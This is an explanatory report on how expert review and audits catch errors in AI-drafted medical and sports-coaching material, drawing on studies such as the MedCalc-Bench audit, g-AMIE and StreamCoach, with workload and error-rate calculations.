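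It is unclear how much training helps. In another trial that Sánchez covers, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model's suggestions. Those who got suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

Advice from people can cause the same bias. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a draft is therefore likely to be similarly biased. In LiveClin, the medical exam described earlier, senior physicians checked the first reviewers' work, which is a useful safeguard but gives weaker evidence than two separate judgements.

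### What reviewers should see first

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers form an opinion before they see the AI's output. Sánchez proposes this for diagnosis, with the clinician forming hypotheses first and then treating the output as one piece of evidence. The idea is plausible, but the review cites no trial of it.

For a stored item, the reviewer could read the question and note what a good answer must include and avoid before opening the draft. A physician who has read only the message about the sick child has a fair chance of thinking of diabetes, but is less likely to think of it after reading a fluent paragraph about stomach viruses. The notes take a minute or two to write, so it makes sense to require them only for items that could do serious harm. The team can also reuse the notes to extend the list of required content it gives the critic.

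The reviewer needs the source passage to check the draft, so the two should appear side by side from the start. The critic's verdict should stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The critic's specific objections are worth showing after that, since they may include a contradiction that the reviewer missed. The reviewer can then change the decision, and the system should store both versions. There is little reason to show a bare "pass" from the critic at any stage, because it gives the reviewer nothing to check.

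### Whether review improves the drafts

The best evidence on how expert review changes AI drafts is mixed. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but leaves medical advice to a physician. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. After each interview, g-AMIE wrote a note proposing a diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job.

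Twenty experienced physicians then edited the notes and decided whether to send the messages, without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had done each interview. Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. The physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE or the human interviewers had made up.

But independent physicians who compared the notes before and after their edits found no significant overall improvement in the diagnoses or plans. For g-AMIE's notes, the edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Edits improved diagnoses more often in notes by the early-career physicians (20%) and by the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (16.7%), whose original diagnoses were weaker.

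Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the editors and the raters may have had different ideas of what the notes were for. The editors may also have replaced good diagnoses with worse ones. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases, but access to it helped physicians little. Those with access scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%.

An expert's edit can introduce an error, so it needs checking like any other new text. At a minimum, the edited item should go through the rule checks again. If the edit changes a recommendation, a dose or a warning, a second expert should read it too.

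Revision looks more worthwhile in *MedGame* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to turn case reports into interactive stories for medical students. Experts revised ten low-scoring drafts from each of two models. They marked between eight and nine passages per draft for problems such as inaccurate decisions, misleading options and incomplete explanations. The average score for medical accuracy rose from 6.40 to 8.07 out of 10 for Gemini 3 Pro's drafts, and from 6.20 to 7.87 for a smaller Qwen model's.

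These gains are probably larger than a team would see on typical drafts. Wu, Zhou and colleagues picked the drafts because they had scored badly, so the experts had plenty to fix. Some drafts may also have scored low by chance and would have scored higher if marked again without changes. GPT-5.2 was the project's usual judge, and if it also scored the revisions, the figures are a model's ratings of the experts' work.

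The two studies are compatible. Experts seem to add most to weak drafts and may do harm when they rework good ones. It would help to tell reviewers that accepting a draft unchanged is a respectable decision, and to ask them for a reason with every edit that changes the substance.

### Choosing which drafts need an expert

If experts are most useful on weak drafts, one option is to send them only the drafts on which the automatic checks disagree. Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, tested this on statements that software had extracted from computer science papers, such as that text classification includes text processing. They compared nine ways of checking a test set of about 3,600 statements. Three used only people, three used only language models and three used both.

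Asking people only when the automated methods disagreed took little human work and gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score was 82%, five points above the original pipeline's. Checking with language models alone raised precision more, but it rejected so many correct statements that F1 fell.

For a medical collection, F1 may be the wrong thing to maximise. Precision here is the share of accepted statements that are correct, so the remaining error rate is 100% minus precision:

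| Checking method | Precision | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 75% | 25% |
| People consulted on disagreements | up to 80% | 20% or more |
| Language models only | up to 87% | 13% or more |

A wrong item about ankle sprains can injure someone, while a missing one is only a nuisance, so a team that can easily draft more items should accept losing some correct ones to reduce errors. The table also does not justify leaving people out, because Tsaneva and colleagues consulted them only on disputed statements. The result might have been different if people had also checked the statements most likely to cause trouble.

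Disagreement between checks is also a poor way to find errors that all the checks miss. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 missed most of the errors that Opus had missed, and experts who reviewed only disagreements would never have seen those errors. Experts should therefore review every item that could seriously harm someone, regardless of the checks, and a random selection of the other items that passed every check.

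### Ninety approvals a day

Some teams have experts approve every item. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) did this for the multiple-choice questions and model-written explanations used to train a Chinese medical model. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed 362,130 candidates and kept 311,088, each approved by at least two licensed clinicians.

A rough calculation gives the load:

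311,088 items × 2 approvals = 622,176 approvals

622,176 ÷ 160 physicians ≈ 3,900 approvals each

3,900 ÷ 43 working days ≈ 90 approvals a day

This is a minimum because it excludes time spent on rejected items and rewriting. A physician who reviewed for eight hours a day would have had about five minutes per approval, and one who reviewed for two hours around hospital work would have had 80 seconds. LiveClin's physicians spent 57 minutes per question set, though each set contained several questions and senior physicians checked the reviews.

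Five minutes is enough to check the answer to most multiple-choice questions, but it is tight for a reviewer who must work through every step of an explanation and consider what is missing, 90 times a day for two months. According to Srinivasan and Menzies in *What Should an LLM Know* (2026), knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected five to ten rules a day from an expert. Stating a rule takes longer than approving a finished text, but probably not ten times longer if the reviewer thinks carefully before approving.

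The physicians' scores raise a similar doubt. They rated items from 0 to 2 on five criteria. For completeness of information, 94.6% of the items with full records got a 1 and 5.4% got a 0, so practically none got full marks. The scores for the structure of the reasoning were almost the same. Yet 81% of items needed no edits, so many passed unedited although the physicians hadn't rated them as fully complete. Perhaps the instructions made a 2 nearly impossible to get, or the physicians got used to giving the middle score.

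It is also unclear what the two approvals covered. Ding and colleagues describe a first pass in which physicians checked the question and its answer, and a second in which licensed experts checked the explanation. If those passes count as the two approvals, only one person checked the explanation for most items. In the methods section, they explicitly describe two independent evaluations only for items that went to an expert panel.

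DeepSeek-R1 answered each question up to five times, and the 6.4% that it got wrong every time went to that panel. This test is cheap and will often reveal a wrong answer key, but it can't detect a mistake that DeepSeek-R1 shares, and it doesn't check the explanations.

The paper's account of the removed items is muddled. It states that "among retained items" 81% needed no edits, 16% were revised and 3% were removed, but a removed item can't be among those retained. The methods section also gives a third total, 320,710 questions. Since 97% of 320,710 is almost exactly 311,088, the percentages probably describe 320,710 questions that reached a late stage of review, after about 41,000 others had dropped out. If so, reviewers removed only 3% of the questions at that stage. Without a test of the reviewers, nobody can tell whether this was because the questions were very good by then or because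 tired reviewers approved nearly everything.

### Who should review, and how many people per item

By Ding and colleagues' own breakdown, 90% of their 160 reviewers were residents, meaning doctors still in specialist training, and 47% were in their first or second year. The paper nevertheless describes all 160 as independent practitioners or staff physicians. Residents know a great deal and are easier to recruit than senior doctors, but the least experienced readers in the mammography and brain-scan experiments were also the most easily misled. A team that relies on trainees should therefore expect them to accept more bad drafts. The same researchers used two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist to grade answers to 30 cases about medication safety.

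The right specialist depends on what could be wrong with the item. The earlier draft gave a heart-rate target to someone on a beta blocker. A fitness coach could judge whether the walking plan was sensible but might not know that the drug makes the target unsafe, whereas a cardiologist or pharmacist would. For breath-hold training, the team needs both a coach who knows how swimmers train and a doctor who knows about blackouts. The team should record which part of the item each person checked, so that nobody mistakes the coach's approval for a medical one.

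Reviewers can miss errors even when they work in the right field. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed some while answering ordinary primary care messages, which is part of their job.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. Those physicians caught about a third of the errors. If two such reviewers read each item separately and either can reject it, the share of errors that both miss is:

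(2/3) × (2/3) = 4/9, or 44%

Three reviewers would still miss 30% of errors. As with critics, the true shares missed will be higher if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. False rejections also rise with each reviewer who can reject an item. A single reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss only 40%, which is less than the two reviewers would miss together. It is therefore better to improve one reviewer's conditions first, by shortening sessions, providing a list of required content and hiding the critic's verdict, and then add a second reviewer for the dangerous items.

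### When experts disagree

A second reviewer also reveals which items are open to dispute. Srinivasan and Menzies had gpt-oss-120b propose rules about software, such as how a database's settings affect its speed. Nine specialists with 2 to 30 years of experience reviewed 61 of these rules by email. They accepted 47 as valid, modified 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5.

The "unsure" option is worth copying because, with only "accept" and "reject", the specialists would have had to guess on those five rules, and their guesses would have looked like expert judgements. An item marked "unsure" should go to someone with the relevant knowledge and shouldn't count as half an approval.

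Two of the specialists reviewed the same eight rules about a simulated software project. Each accepted six, but one modified two and the other was unsure about two. They reached different verdicts on at least three rules. One disputed rule was that more changes to a project's requirements are likely to raise its cost and leave staff idle more often. The specialist with 30 years of experience accepted it unchanged, but the other objected that it didn't apply to tiny changes and added a condition about the scope of the changes.

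The disagreement made no practical difference in that experiment, because a search program looking for good settings reached the same typical result with either specialist's rules. The program measured how well each candidate performed, so it could make up for an imperfect rule, but a swimmer who reads a bad item has no such safeguard. The study is also weak evidence that expert review was needed. A free search method with no language model or experts ranked among the best on seven of eight tasks, as many as the reviewed rules did, although the reviewed rules gave somewhat better typical results on most tasks.

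In sport, experts often agree on what to change but not on how much. *PoseForge* (Dash and Narechania, 2026) presents a tool that reconstructs a cricket batter's movements from video and suggests corrections. Two experts independently adjusted the batter's posture to what they considered ideal. They largely agreed on the direction of each change, such as a wider stance, but differed on its size, mostly because of their coaching styles. Of 30 pieces of feedback from the tool's language model, an open model from 2024, they rated 23 correct, 4 partly correct and 3 incorrect.

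Dash and Narechania interviewed eleven cricket experts, who treated balance, a stable head and joint alignment as fundamentals for every player, and much of the rest as style. One coach said, "You cannot tell an unorthodox player to bat like Virat Kohli," and several experts wanted norms for the individual player instead of universal ones.

How to settle a disagreement between reviewers depends on what it is about. If they disagree about a fact, someone should check the source or, for a clinical score, recompute it. If one reviewer has thought of an exception, as the software specialist did, it usually belongs in the item. If they differ about size or style, the item should give a range or only the direction, because a vote would turn one coach's preference into a rule.

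Majority votes are most dangerous on safety questions. If two reviewers approve an item on breath-holding and a third thinks it could cause a blackout, the item should stay out until somebody has answered the objection. Whoever settles the matter should read the reviewers' reasons without their names or seniority, since a famous name can bias a judgement. The record should keep the original verdicts even after the reviewers agree. Gupta and colleagues could report how far their three clinicians agreed on the cancer rules only because each had first judged the rules alone.

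### A review procedure

The following procedure is one way to put this evidence into practice. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Sort the drafts by possible harm before looking at the critics' verdicts. Anything about doses, medicines, emergencies, breath-holding or exercise with a serious illness goes into the high-risk group.
2. Give each high-risk draft to two specialists who can't see each other's decisions. Before opening the draft, they read the question and note what the answer must include and avoid.
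3. Give the other drafts to one reviewer each, starting with those on which the automatic checks disagreed. If there are too many, review all the disputed ones and a random selection of the rest, and label the others as not reviewed by an expert.
4. Show the source passage with the draft, and hide the critic's verdict until the reviewer has decided. Offer four decisions: accept, edit, reject and unsure.
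5. Send every edited item back through the rule checks, and have a second expert read any edit that changes the advice.
6. Hold an item if any reviewer raises a safety objection, until a specialist who wasn't involved has resolved it in writing.
7. Limit the length of sessions and record the time per item. A reviewer who approves long explanations in 20 seconds each is probably not reading them.
8. Mix planted errors into the queue from the first day.

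Suppose a team has 1,000 drafts to review. If 200 are high-risk and each takes two specialists 15 minutes apiece, those need 100 hours. Another 150 on which the checks disagreed take one reviewer 10 minutes each, or 25 hours. The remaining 650 take 5 minutes each, or 54 hours. Adding 50 drafts with planted errors, 20 of them high-risk, brings the total to roughly 190 hours. Four reviewers each working two hours a day would need about five weeks. These times are guesses, and a team should replace them with its own after a trial with 30 or 40 drafts.

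The team can prepare the planted errors the same way as for testing a critic, again making at least half of them omissions. Some should imitate the faulty messages in Biro and colleagues' simulation, where a fluent draft missed an emergency. The queue also needs confirmed items left unchanged, to measure false rejections. An edit counts as a detection only if it fixes the planted error.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which drafts have them. Knowing this may keep them more alert, though that benefit is less certain than the value of measuring their detection rate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated detection rate of 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The results are therefore better used to judge the review process than to rank individual reviewers.

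In the invented collection, at least one of the two specialists might catch 16 of the 20 high-risk errors, while the single reviewers catch only 9 of the other 30. The team should then stop approving lower-risk items until it knows why the single reviewers missed so many errors. If they missed most of them late in long sessions, the sessions should be shorter. If most of the missed errors were omissions from the drafts, the reviewers need a list of required content. The items the single reviewers have already approved should go back into the review queue.

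Every planted error needs a hidden identifier, and a program should block the release of any item that has one. Otherwise an expert could miss the error and approve the item, and the test itself would have added dangerous advice to the collection.

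## Auditing an accepted collection

Finding the mistakes that remain in an accepted collection takes an audit, a fresh check of accepted items that doesn't rely on the earlier verdicts. Planting errors only tests how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. The team's records won't help much, since every accepted item has a clean record.

The best-documented case is MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether language models can calculate clinical scores from patient notes. Its makers described the 1,047 test questions as manually reviewed. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) estimates that at least 27% of the benchmark's answers are wrong or impossible to compute.

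### How MedCalc-Bench got its answers

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) built *MedCalc-Bench* around 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that doctors use to work out scores. They started with about 180,000 public patient notes, mostly from published case reports. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, and GPT-4 extracted the facts that each calculator needed, such as age or blood pressure. Medical professionals checked and corrected these facts, and a script for each calculator then did the arithmetic. For 21 calculators with no suitable notes, clinicians wrote fictional ones or computer templates generated them.

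If a note didn't mention a yes-or-no fact, the script treated the fact as false. This is the same closed-world assumption that caused trouble in the cancer rules.

Extraction errors are easy to overlook, even in a published paper. The appendix of the MedCalc-Bench paper shows a sample output from the matching step that lists a patient's bilirubin, a substance in the blood, as "0.34 centimeters", which is the thickness of his gallbladder wall. It also lists his pulse of 110 as his blood pressure. This step only selected notes, so these errors didn't themselves produce a wrong answer, but GPT-4 made similar ones in the next step.

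### One score, step by step

The LACE score estimates a patient's risk of death or readmission soon after leaving hospital. Ye and colleagues use it to show how such a score works, though it isn't one of the 55 calculators. Their invented patient is a 72-year-old man with diabetes who came in through the emergency department with worsening heart failure and stayed four days. He had visited the emergency department twice in the previous five months.

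| Part of the score | Fact from the note | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 4 days | 4 |
| Acuity of admission | Emergency | 3 |
| Comorbidity (Charlson index) | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency visits in the past six months | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 11 |

An error can enter at each step. If the matching model picks a patient who is still in hospital, nobody knows the length of stay yet, so the score has no correct value. If the extracting model fails to record that the admission was an emergency, and the script treats the missing fact as false, the patient gets 8 points instead of 11. Even if all the facts are correct, the script may add up the points wrongly.

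Ye and colleagues found real errors of all three kinds. One question asked for the anion gap, which helps doctors find out why a patient's blood is too acidic, with a correction for the protein albumin. The note gave no albumin value. GPT-4 took the haemoglobin value, 17.1, and recorded it as albumin, although no living person has an albumin level that high. The script then worked out:

136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

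Before the correction, the gap was 30, which is very high and fits a patient whose blood was dangerously acidic. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is meaningless. A simple rule that rejects impossible laboratory values would have stopped it, but the people who verified the extracted facts let it through.

In another case, the matching step had matched a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low with a correction for high blood sugar. A faulty script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one fact twice.

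### An audit in three phases

Physicians' time was the scarcest resource, so Ye and colleagues ran automated checks first and used the results to decide what physicians should review.

In phase one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, audited each answer using web search. It received the note, the question, the stored answer, the extracted facts and an explanation of the calculation. The researchers told it to flag only real problems and ignore rounding differences. They ran it five times per question and counted an answer as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. By that standard, 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%) were likely errors, spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician agreed with all seven flags he checked in his own field, but he had read the model's critique first, so automation bias may have influenced him.

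Phase two was a blind recomputation, in which someone works out the answer again without seeing the stored one. Gemini received only the note and the question, and could search the web and run code. It could also answer "unknown" if the note lacked something essential. Again there were five runs, and a new answer counted if at least four agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This produced new answers for 887 questions. The researchers then measured how far each numerical answer was from the original:

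difference = |old − new| / larger of the two

A relative difference above 5% between answers counted as a likely error. In the LACE example, 8 and 11 differ by 3/11, or 27%. By this measure, 220 of the original answers were probably wrong. Gemini judged another 66 questions impossible to answer, which brings the total to 286 of 1,047 questions, or 27.3%.

In phase three, three physicians, all co-authors of the study, recomputed 50 of those 286 disputed answers. They too received only the note and the question, and could look up the scoring rules. Their answers matched Gemini's in 37 cases (74%, 95% confidence interval 60% to 84%) and the original answers in 10 (20%, interval 11% to 33%).

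Hiding the stored answer guards against automation bias. A reviewer who is shown −2.75 with a tidy calculation might check only the arithmetic, but one who has to work out the corrected gap will look for the albumin value and notice that it is missing.

### How much the figures prove

The original answers' 20% accuracy is much lower than a random sample of MedCalc-Bench would have shown. Ye and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the old and new answers differed, counted every "unknown" as the largest possible difference, and took the 50 from that list. This is a good way to find errors with few physician hours, but it also makes Gemini's answers look worse, since disputed questions tend to be difficult.

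The estimate of "at least 27%" could be too low or too high. The true rate could be higher because 160 questions got no new answer and the estimate counts none of them as wrong. It could also be lower, since the physicians sided with the original answer in 10 of the 50 disputed cases, so some of the 286 are probably sound. The phases also used different standards. In phase two, a score of 3 instead of 4 was a likely error, while in phase three the researchers accepted a one-point difference on scores below 20.

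The two automated phases gave nearly the same rate, which Ye and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. This is weak support because Gemini 2.5 Pro did both phases. Taking a vote across five runs removes random slips, but if Gemini consistently misreads a scoring rule, all five runs will probably give the same wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge this. Using another company's model for one phase would have cost little and made the agreement more convincing.

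No physician recomputed the 601 answers on which Gemini agreed with the original. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread a note in the same way, the audit could not have found the error.

The physicians' answers are also uncertain because only one physician saw each case. The physician may have been wrong in some of the 13 cases where they disagreed with Gemini. A second physician could have reviewed those 13 in a few hours at most.

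Some questions don't have a single right answer. The physicians' comments often mention notes that cover weeks or months of illness, with no indication of whether the score should describe the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge. The answer can also depend on which version of a rule applies. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent amount of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied daily methadone doses above 60 mg by 12, but the current figure is 4.7, and some states still seem to follow the older rule. A patient on 70 mg of methadone a day is taking the equivalent of 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. An auditor who finds such an item should have the question rewritten to name the date and the rule, because replacing one number with another won't resolve the ambiguity.

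### Checking the scripts

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared the scripts for all 55 calculators with their clinical sources and wrote tests for each, using language models to help with the review. This audit found more than 20 errors in the code.

The script for the Charlson index had a typing mistake. It looked for "liver_diease", so no patient with liver disease got the points for it. The index is also part of LACE, so a LACE script that relied on this code would have been wrong too. Another script calculated morphine equivalents for patches of fentanyl, a strong opioid, by multiplying the dose by 0.13 instead of 2.4. For a patch that releases 50 micrograms an hour, it would have given 6.5 mg a day instead of 120 mg.

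Not all of the changes corrected mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe also replaced one liver score with a newer version, which is an update.

Reading 55 scripts is far less work than recomputing 1,047 answers, and correcting a script fixes every answer that depends on it. But reading the scripts can't reveal that a model mistook haemoglobin for albumin. A team that generates items with shared code, prompts or templates should therefore audit both those and the finished items.

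Corrected versions of MedCalc-Bench have since been released, and these need auditing too. Krohn-Grimberghe tested models on one of them, called "Verified", and examined 58 questions that GPT-5.2 still got wrong. In 19 of these, the stored answer or the scoring seemed to be at fault.

### What the wrong answers did

The most direct damage was to the exam's results. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 questions that had new answers. Graded against the original answers, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4%. The researchers calculate that these scores understate the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

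Some of that difference may not be real. Physicians had checked only 50 of the questions, and nearly all the other new answers came from Gemini. The tested models had the same kinds of tools as Gemini, web search and code, and may have made some of the same mistakes. Bad reference answers also weren't the only reason for low scores on this exam. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%.

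Companies and researchers had meanwhile been relying on the original answers. When Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.4% on MedCalc-Bench. Ye and colleagues reran the test and concluded that the company had probably used the original version. At least some researchers have since switched to the corrected release, and *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) cites the audits as a reason for using it.

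Wrong answers do further harm when teams train models on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions. A program rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's new ones. Each copy tried every question eight times, and training made the attempts that scored above the average for that question more likely. When the answer used for scoring is wrong, this method rewards the model for repeating the error and discourages correct attempts.

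Both copies initially answered 28% of the 50 physician-checked questions correctly. Late in training, the copy with the new answers averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points, or about seven questions. The published interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, looks too narrow for so few questions, apparently because it describes score variation between saved versions of the model.

The 50 questions were also the ones on which the two sets of answers differed most, so they exaggerate the effect on ordinary questions. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 questions, but those were scored mostly against Gemini's own answers, which favours the copy trained on them. The gap was about 0.9 points on a general medical exam and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench. Some of the gain may come from learning when to answer "unknown", because the original answers never rewarded that. Still, the two training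 runs differed only in the answers, and the copy trained on the new answers did better in every comparison.

### An audit in sport

*StreamCoach* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest counterpart in sport, but much simpler. It turned experts' spoken comments on 1,213 videos of basketball, football and bouldering into training material for a coaching model. One language model split the comments into single claims, such as "the plant foot lands too far behind the ball". A second extracted claims separately, and the researchers dropped 3,403 of 51,596 claims because the two models disagreed about whether the expert was praising, criticising or only describing. The first model then matched the remaining claims to moments in the video, and a third polished the wording of the spoken feedback.

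Two experienced athletes per sport then audited a random 10% of the videos. They followed each claim from the expert's comment to the final text and marked five types of error:

- the text leaves out an important point the expert made;
- it adds something the expert's comments don't support;
- it changes the meaning, or turns praise into criticism or the reverse;
- it attaches a comment to the wrong moment;
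- the model's written reasoning uses something that hasn't happened yet in the video.

The audit found unsupported content at a rate of 6.2% and no use of future events. The labels for praise and criticism matched the experts' judgments 94.8% of the time, and 88.3% of the timings were accurate to within half a second.

In one case, an expert noted that a footballer leaned back slightly and struck the ball below its centre, but called these details "minutia" and "not something that I would say needs to be changed". The models kept the observations but dropped the judgement that no correction was needed. They then invented a correction, and the final feedback told the player to drive a little further through the ball. In another case, the models changed pressure on a climber's right toe to pressure on her left.

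Because the sample was random, these figures represent the whole collection better than Ye and colleagues' 50 disputed cases do. But they measure only faithfulness to the commentary, not whether the experts' advice was good. The athletes also had the finished text in front of them, which makes it easier to accept a plausible addition such as a reminder to stay composed. Liang and colleagues don't report a rate for omissions or how often the two athletes agreed.

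A smaller check in the same project shows why breaking results down by group is useful. To fill gaps, a model described what athletes were doing in seconds of video that had no expert comments. On a sample, its descriptions were 97.5% accurate for bouldering, 95.0% for football and 25.0% for basketball. The researchers had required 85%, so they used the new descriptions only for bouldering and football. A single average for all three sports might have hidden the failure in basketball, or led the researchers to discard good descriptions for the other two.

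### Auditing a collection of advice

The blind method also works for advice with no single number to recompute, which is most advice. Before opening the stored item, the auditor reads the question and a description of the intended reader and writes down what the answer needs, as in the review of high-risk drafts. For the earlier item about brisk walks on a beta blocker, a cardiologist will probably write that a standard target pulse doesn't suit this person, and then see that the item gives one.

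The auditors should be people who didn't review the items the first time. Any model that helps them should not have drafted or criticised the items. Auditors also need a way to record that a question can't be answered as written. Otherwise they will have to fill in a guessed number, as MedCalc-Bench's scripts did.

It makes sense to audit two sets of items and report them separately. A random set drawn from everything accepted, including items that passed every check easily, shows how common errors are. A targeted set, made up of the items where a fresh model's answers differ most from the stored ones, lets the auditor find more errors per hour. At a guess of 15 minutes per item, auditing 100 random items and 50 targeted ones takes about 38 hours, plus time for a second opinion wherever the auditor disagrees with the stored item. Items about medicines may need longer.

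For every confirmed error, someone should go back through the records to find the step that caused it, as the athletes did with each claim, and then look for other items with the same fault. When the physicians' answers showed that Gemini was consistently misapplying a scoring rule, Ye and colleagues' procedure was to revise Gemini's other answers for that calculator too. In a coaching collection, one wrong target heart rate for someone on a beta blocker is reason enough to search the whole collection, not just the sample, for every item that gives a target heart rate.

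## Estimating the errors that remain

An audit usually covers only part of a collection, so a team has to estimate how many errors are left in the rest. Two formulas show why the acceptance rate can't replace that estimate.

### What the acceptance rate leaves open

Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, s the filter's detection rate and f its false rejection rate. The filter rejects a share s of the wrong drafts, which is ps of all drafts. It also rejects a share f of the correct ones, which is (1 − p)f of all drafts. Together these make up the rejected share:

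r = ps + (1 − p)f

The wrong drafts that get through are p(1 − s) of all drafts. Dividing by the accepted share, 1 − r, gives the remaining error rate:

e = p(1 − s) / (1 − r)

So e is lower than p only if s is higher than f. A filter that rejects wrong and correct drafts equally often shrinks the collection without reducing the share of wrong drafts.

Al-Kabbany and Kassem kept 1,864 of their 1,914 swimming drafts, so r is 50/1,914, or 2.6%. That one number can't determine the three unknowns p, s and f. Even if f is 0, so that all 50 rejected drafts really were wrong, very different values of p and s fit:

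| | Good drafts, effective rules | Poor drafts, weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate (p) | 3% | 20% |
| Detection rate (s) | 87% | 13% |
| Rejected share (r) | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Remaining error rate (e) | 0.4% | 18% |
| Wrong items among the 1,864 | about 7 | about 333 |

Both columns are illustrations, not findings about the dataset. They show only that a collection with a 97% acceptance rate could be excellent or terrible.

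The count does limit how many correct drafts the rules could have rejected. Even if a fifth of the drafts were wrong and all 50 rejected ones were correct, f would be only 50/1,531, or 3.3%. A high acceptance rate is therefore decent evidence that a filter rejects few correct drafts.

A team that has measured s and f with planted errors can solve the first formula for p:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Medical researchers have used this kind of correction to estimate, from imperfect test results, how common COVID-19 was. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimator's use with language models as judges.

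When the filter rejects few drafts, the estimates are very sensitive to f. Suppose a test showed that the swimming rules catch 60% of errors. If f is 0, p is 4.4% and e is 1.8%. If f is 2%, p is 1.1% and e is 0.4%. If f is 3%, p is negative, which is impossible. The team would need well over a thousand confirmed correct items to measure f precisely enough, and planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same quantities but estimates them from a small set of real outputs with expert labels, plus a much larger set with only a judge's labels. Using real outputs avoids the problem with planted errors.

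### The rewrite rate of Resp-Agent

A low rewrite rate can mislead in the same way. In *Resp-Agent*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a system that diagnoses lung disease from recordings of breathing and coughing. A small language model turned existing data, such as a patient's age and symptoms, into 238,074 short clinical summaries to go with the recordings.

A simple program checked all the summaries for three faults and flagged 3,356 as suspicious. Most of these were too long, and the rest were cut off or contained text from the prompt. The researchers gave them to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, along with 2,300 summaries chosen at random from those the program had passed. The stronger model rewrote 1,774 of the suspicious summaries, and the researchers reviewed every rewrite by hand.

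Zhang, Xie and colleagues report an "effective rewrite rate" of 0.75% and take it to confirm that the summaries were very accurate. The rate is 1,774 effective rewrites divided by all 238,074 summaries, but the checking model received only 5,656 of them, so it could not have rewritten any of the other 232,418.

Dividing by 5,656 instead gives 31%, which is also misleading because the program had picked most of those summaries for looking faulty. The random sample is much more informative. The model flagged 116 of its 2,300 summaries, or 5.0% (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 6.0%), and the pipeline didn't edit those 116. If the 5.0% rate holds for everything the program passed, the model would have flagged about 11,800 summaries. Adding the 1,774 rewrites brings the total to 5.7% of the collection, nearly eight times the reported rate.

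The paper also concludes that the faults were mainly technical, because 1,747 of the 1,774 rewrites dealt with excess length or leaked prompts. If that count is right, the published totals imply that the random sample had none of those faults. Its 116 flags must then have been for other reasons, mostly "other quality issue", a category that could include clinical errors.

The checking model may have flagged some summaries that were correct and missed some errors. Two experts could have read the 116 flagged summaries in an afternoon, which would have removed much of this uncertainty.

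### How many items to audit

The most direct estimate of the remaining error rate comes from experts checking a random sample of accepted items. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of that result is:

(1 − e)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the items are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no errors. Higher error rates make a clean sample even less likely, so when experts find no errors in 300 items, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. For a clean sample of n items, the limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 0.1% for 3,000 items. If the experts find one error in 300, the upper limit rises to 1.6%, and with three errors it is 2.6%.

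Halving the limit takes twice as many items and twice the time. At the earlier guess of 15 minutes per item, 300 items take 75 hours and 3,000 take 750.

The size of the collection hardly matters unless the collection is small. If experts checked 300 of the 1,864 swimming items and found no errors, the upper limit would be about 17 wrong items in the collection, or 0.9%. To show that at most one item was wrong, they would have to check about 1,450 items and find no errors, so they might as well check them all.

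This arithmetic requires a random sample, unlike the 50 disputed MedCalc-Bench answers in Ye and colleagues' audit.

### Severe errors need their own estimate

An upper limit of 1% on the error rate may be fine for spelling mistakes but unacceptable for advice that could cause someone to drown. If one item in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. At that rate, a collection of 100,000 items would contain 100 dangerous ones.

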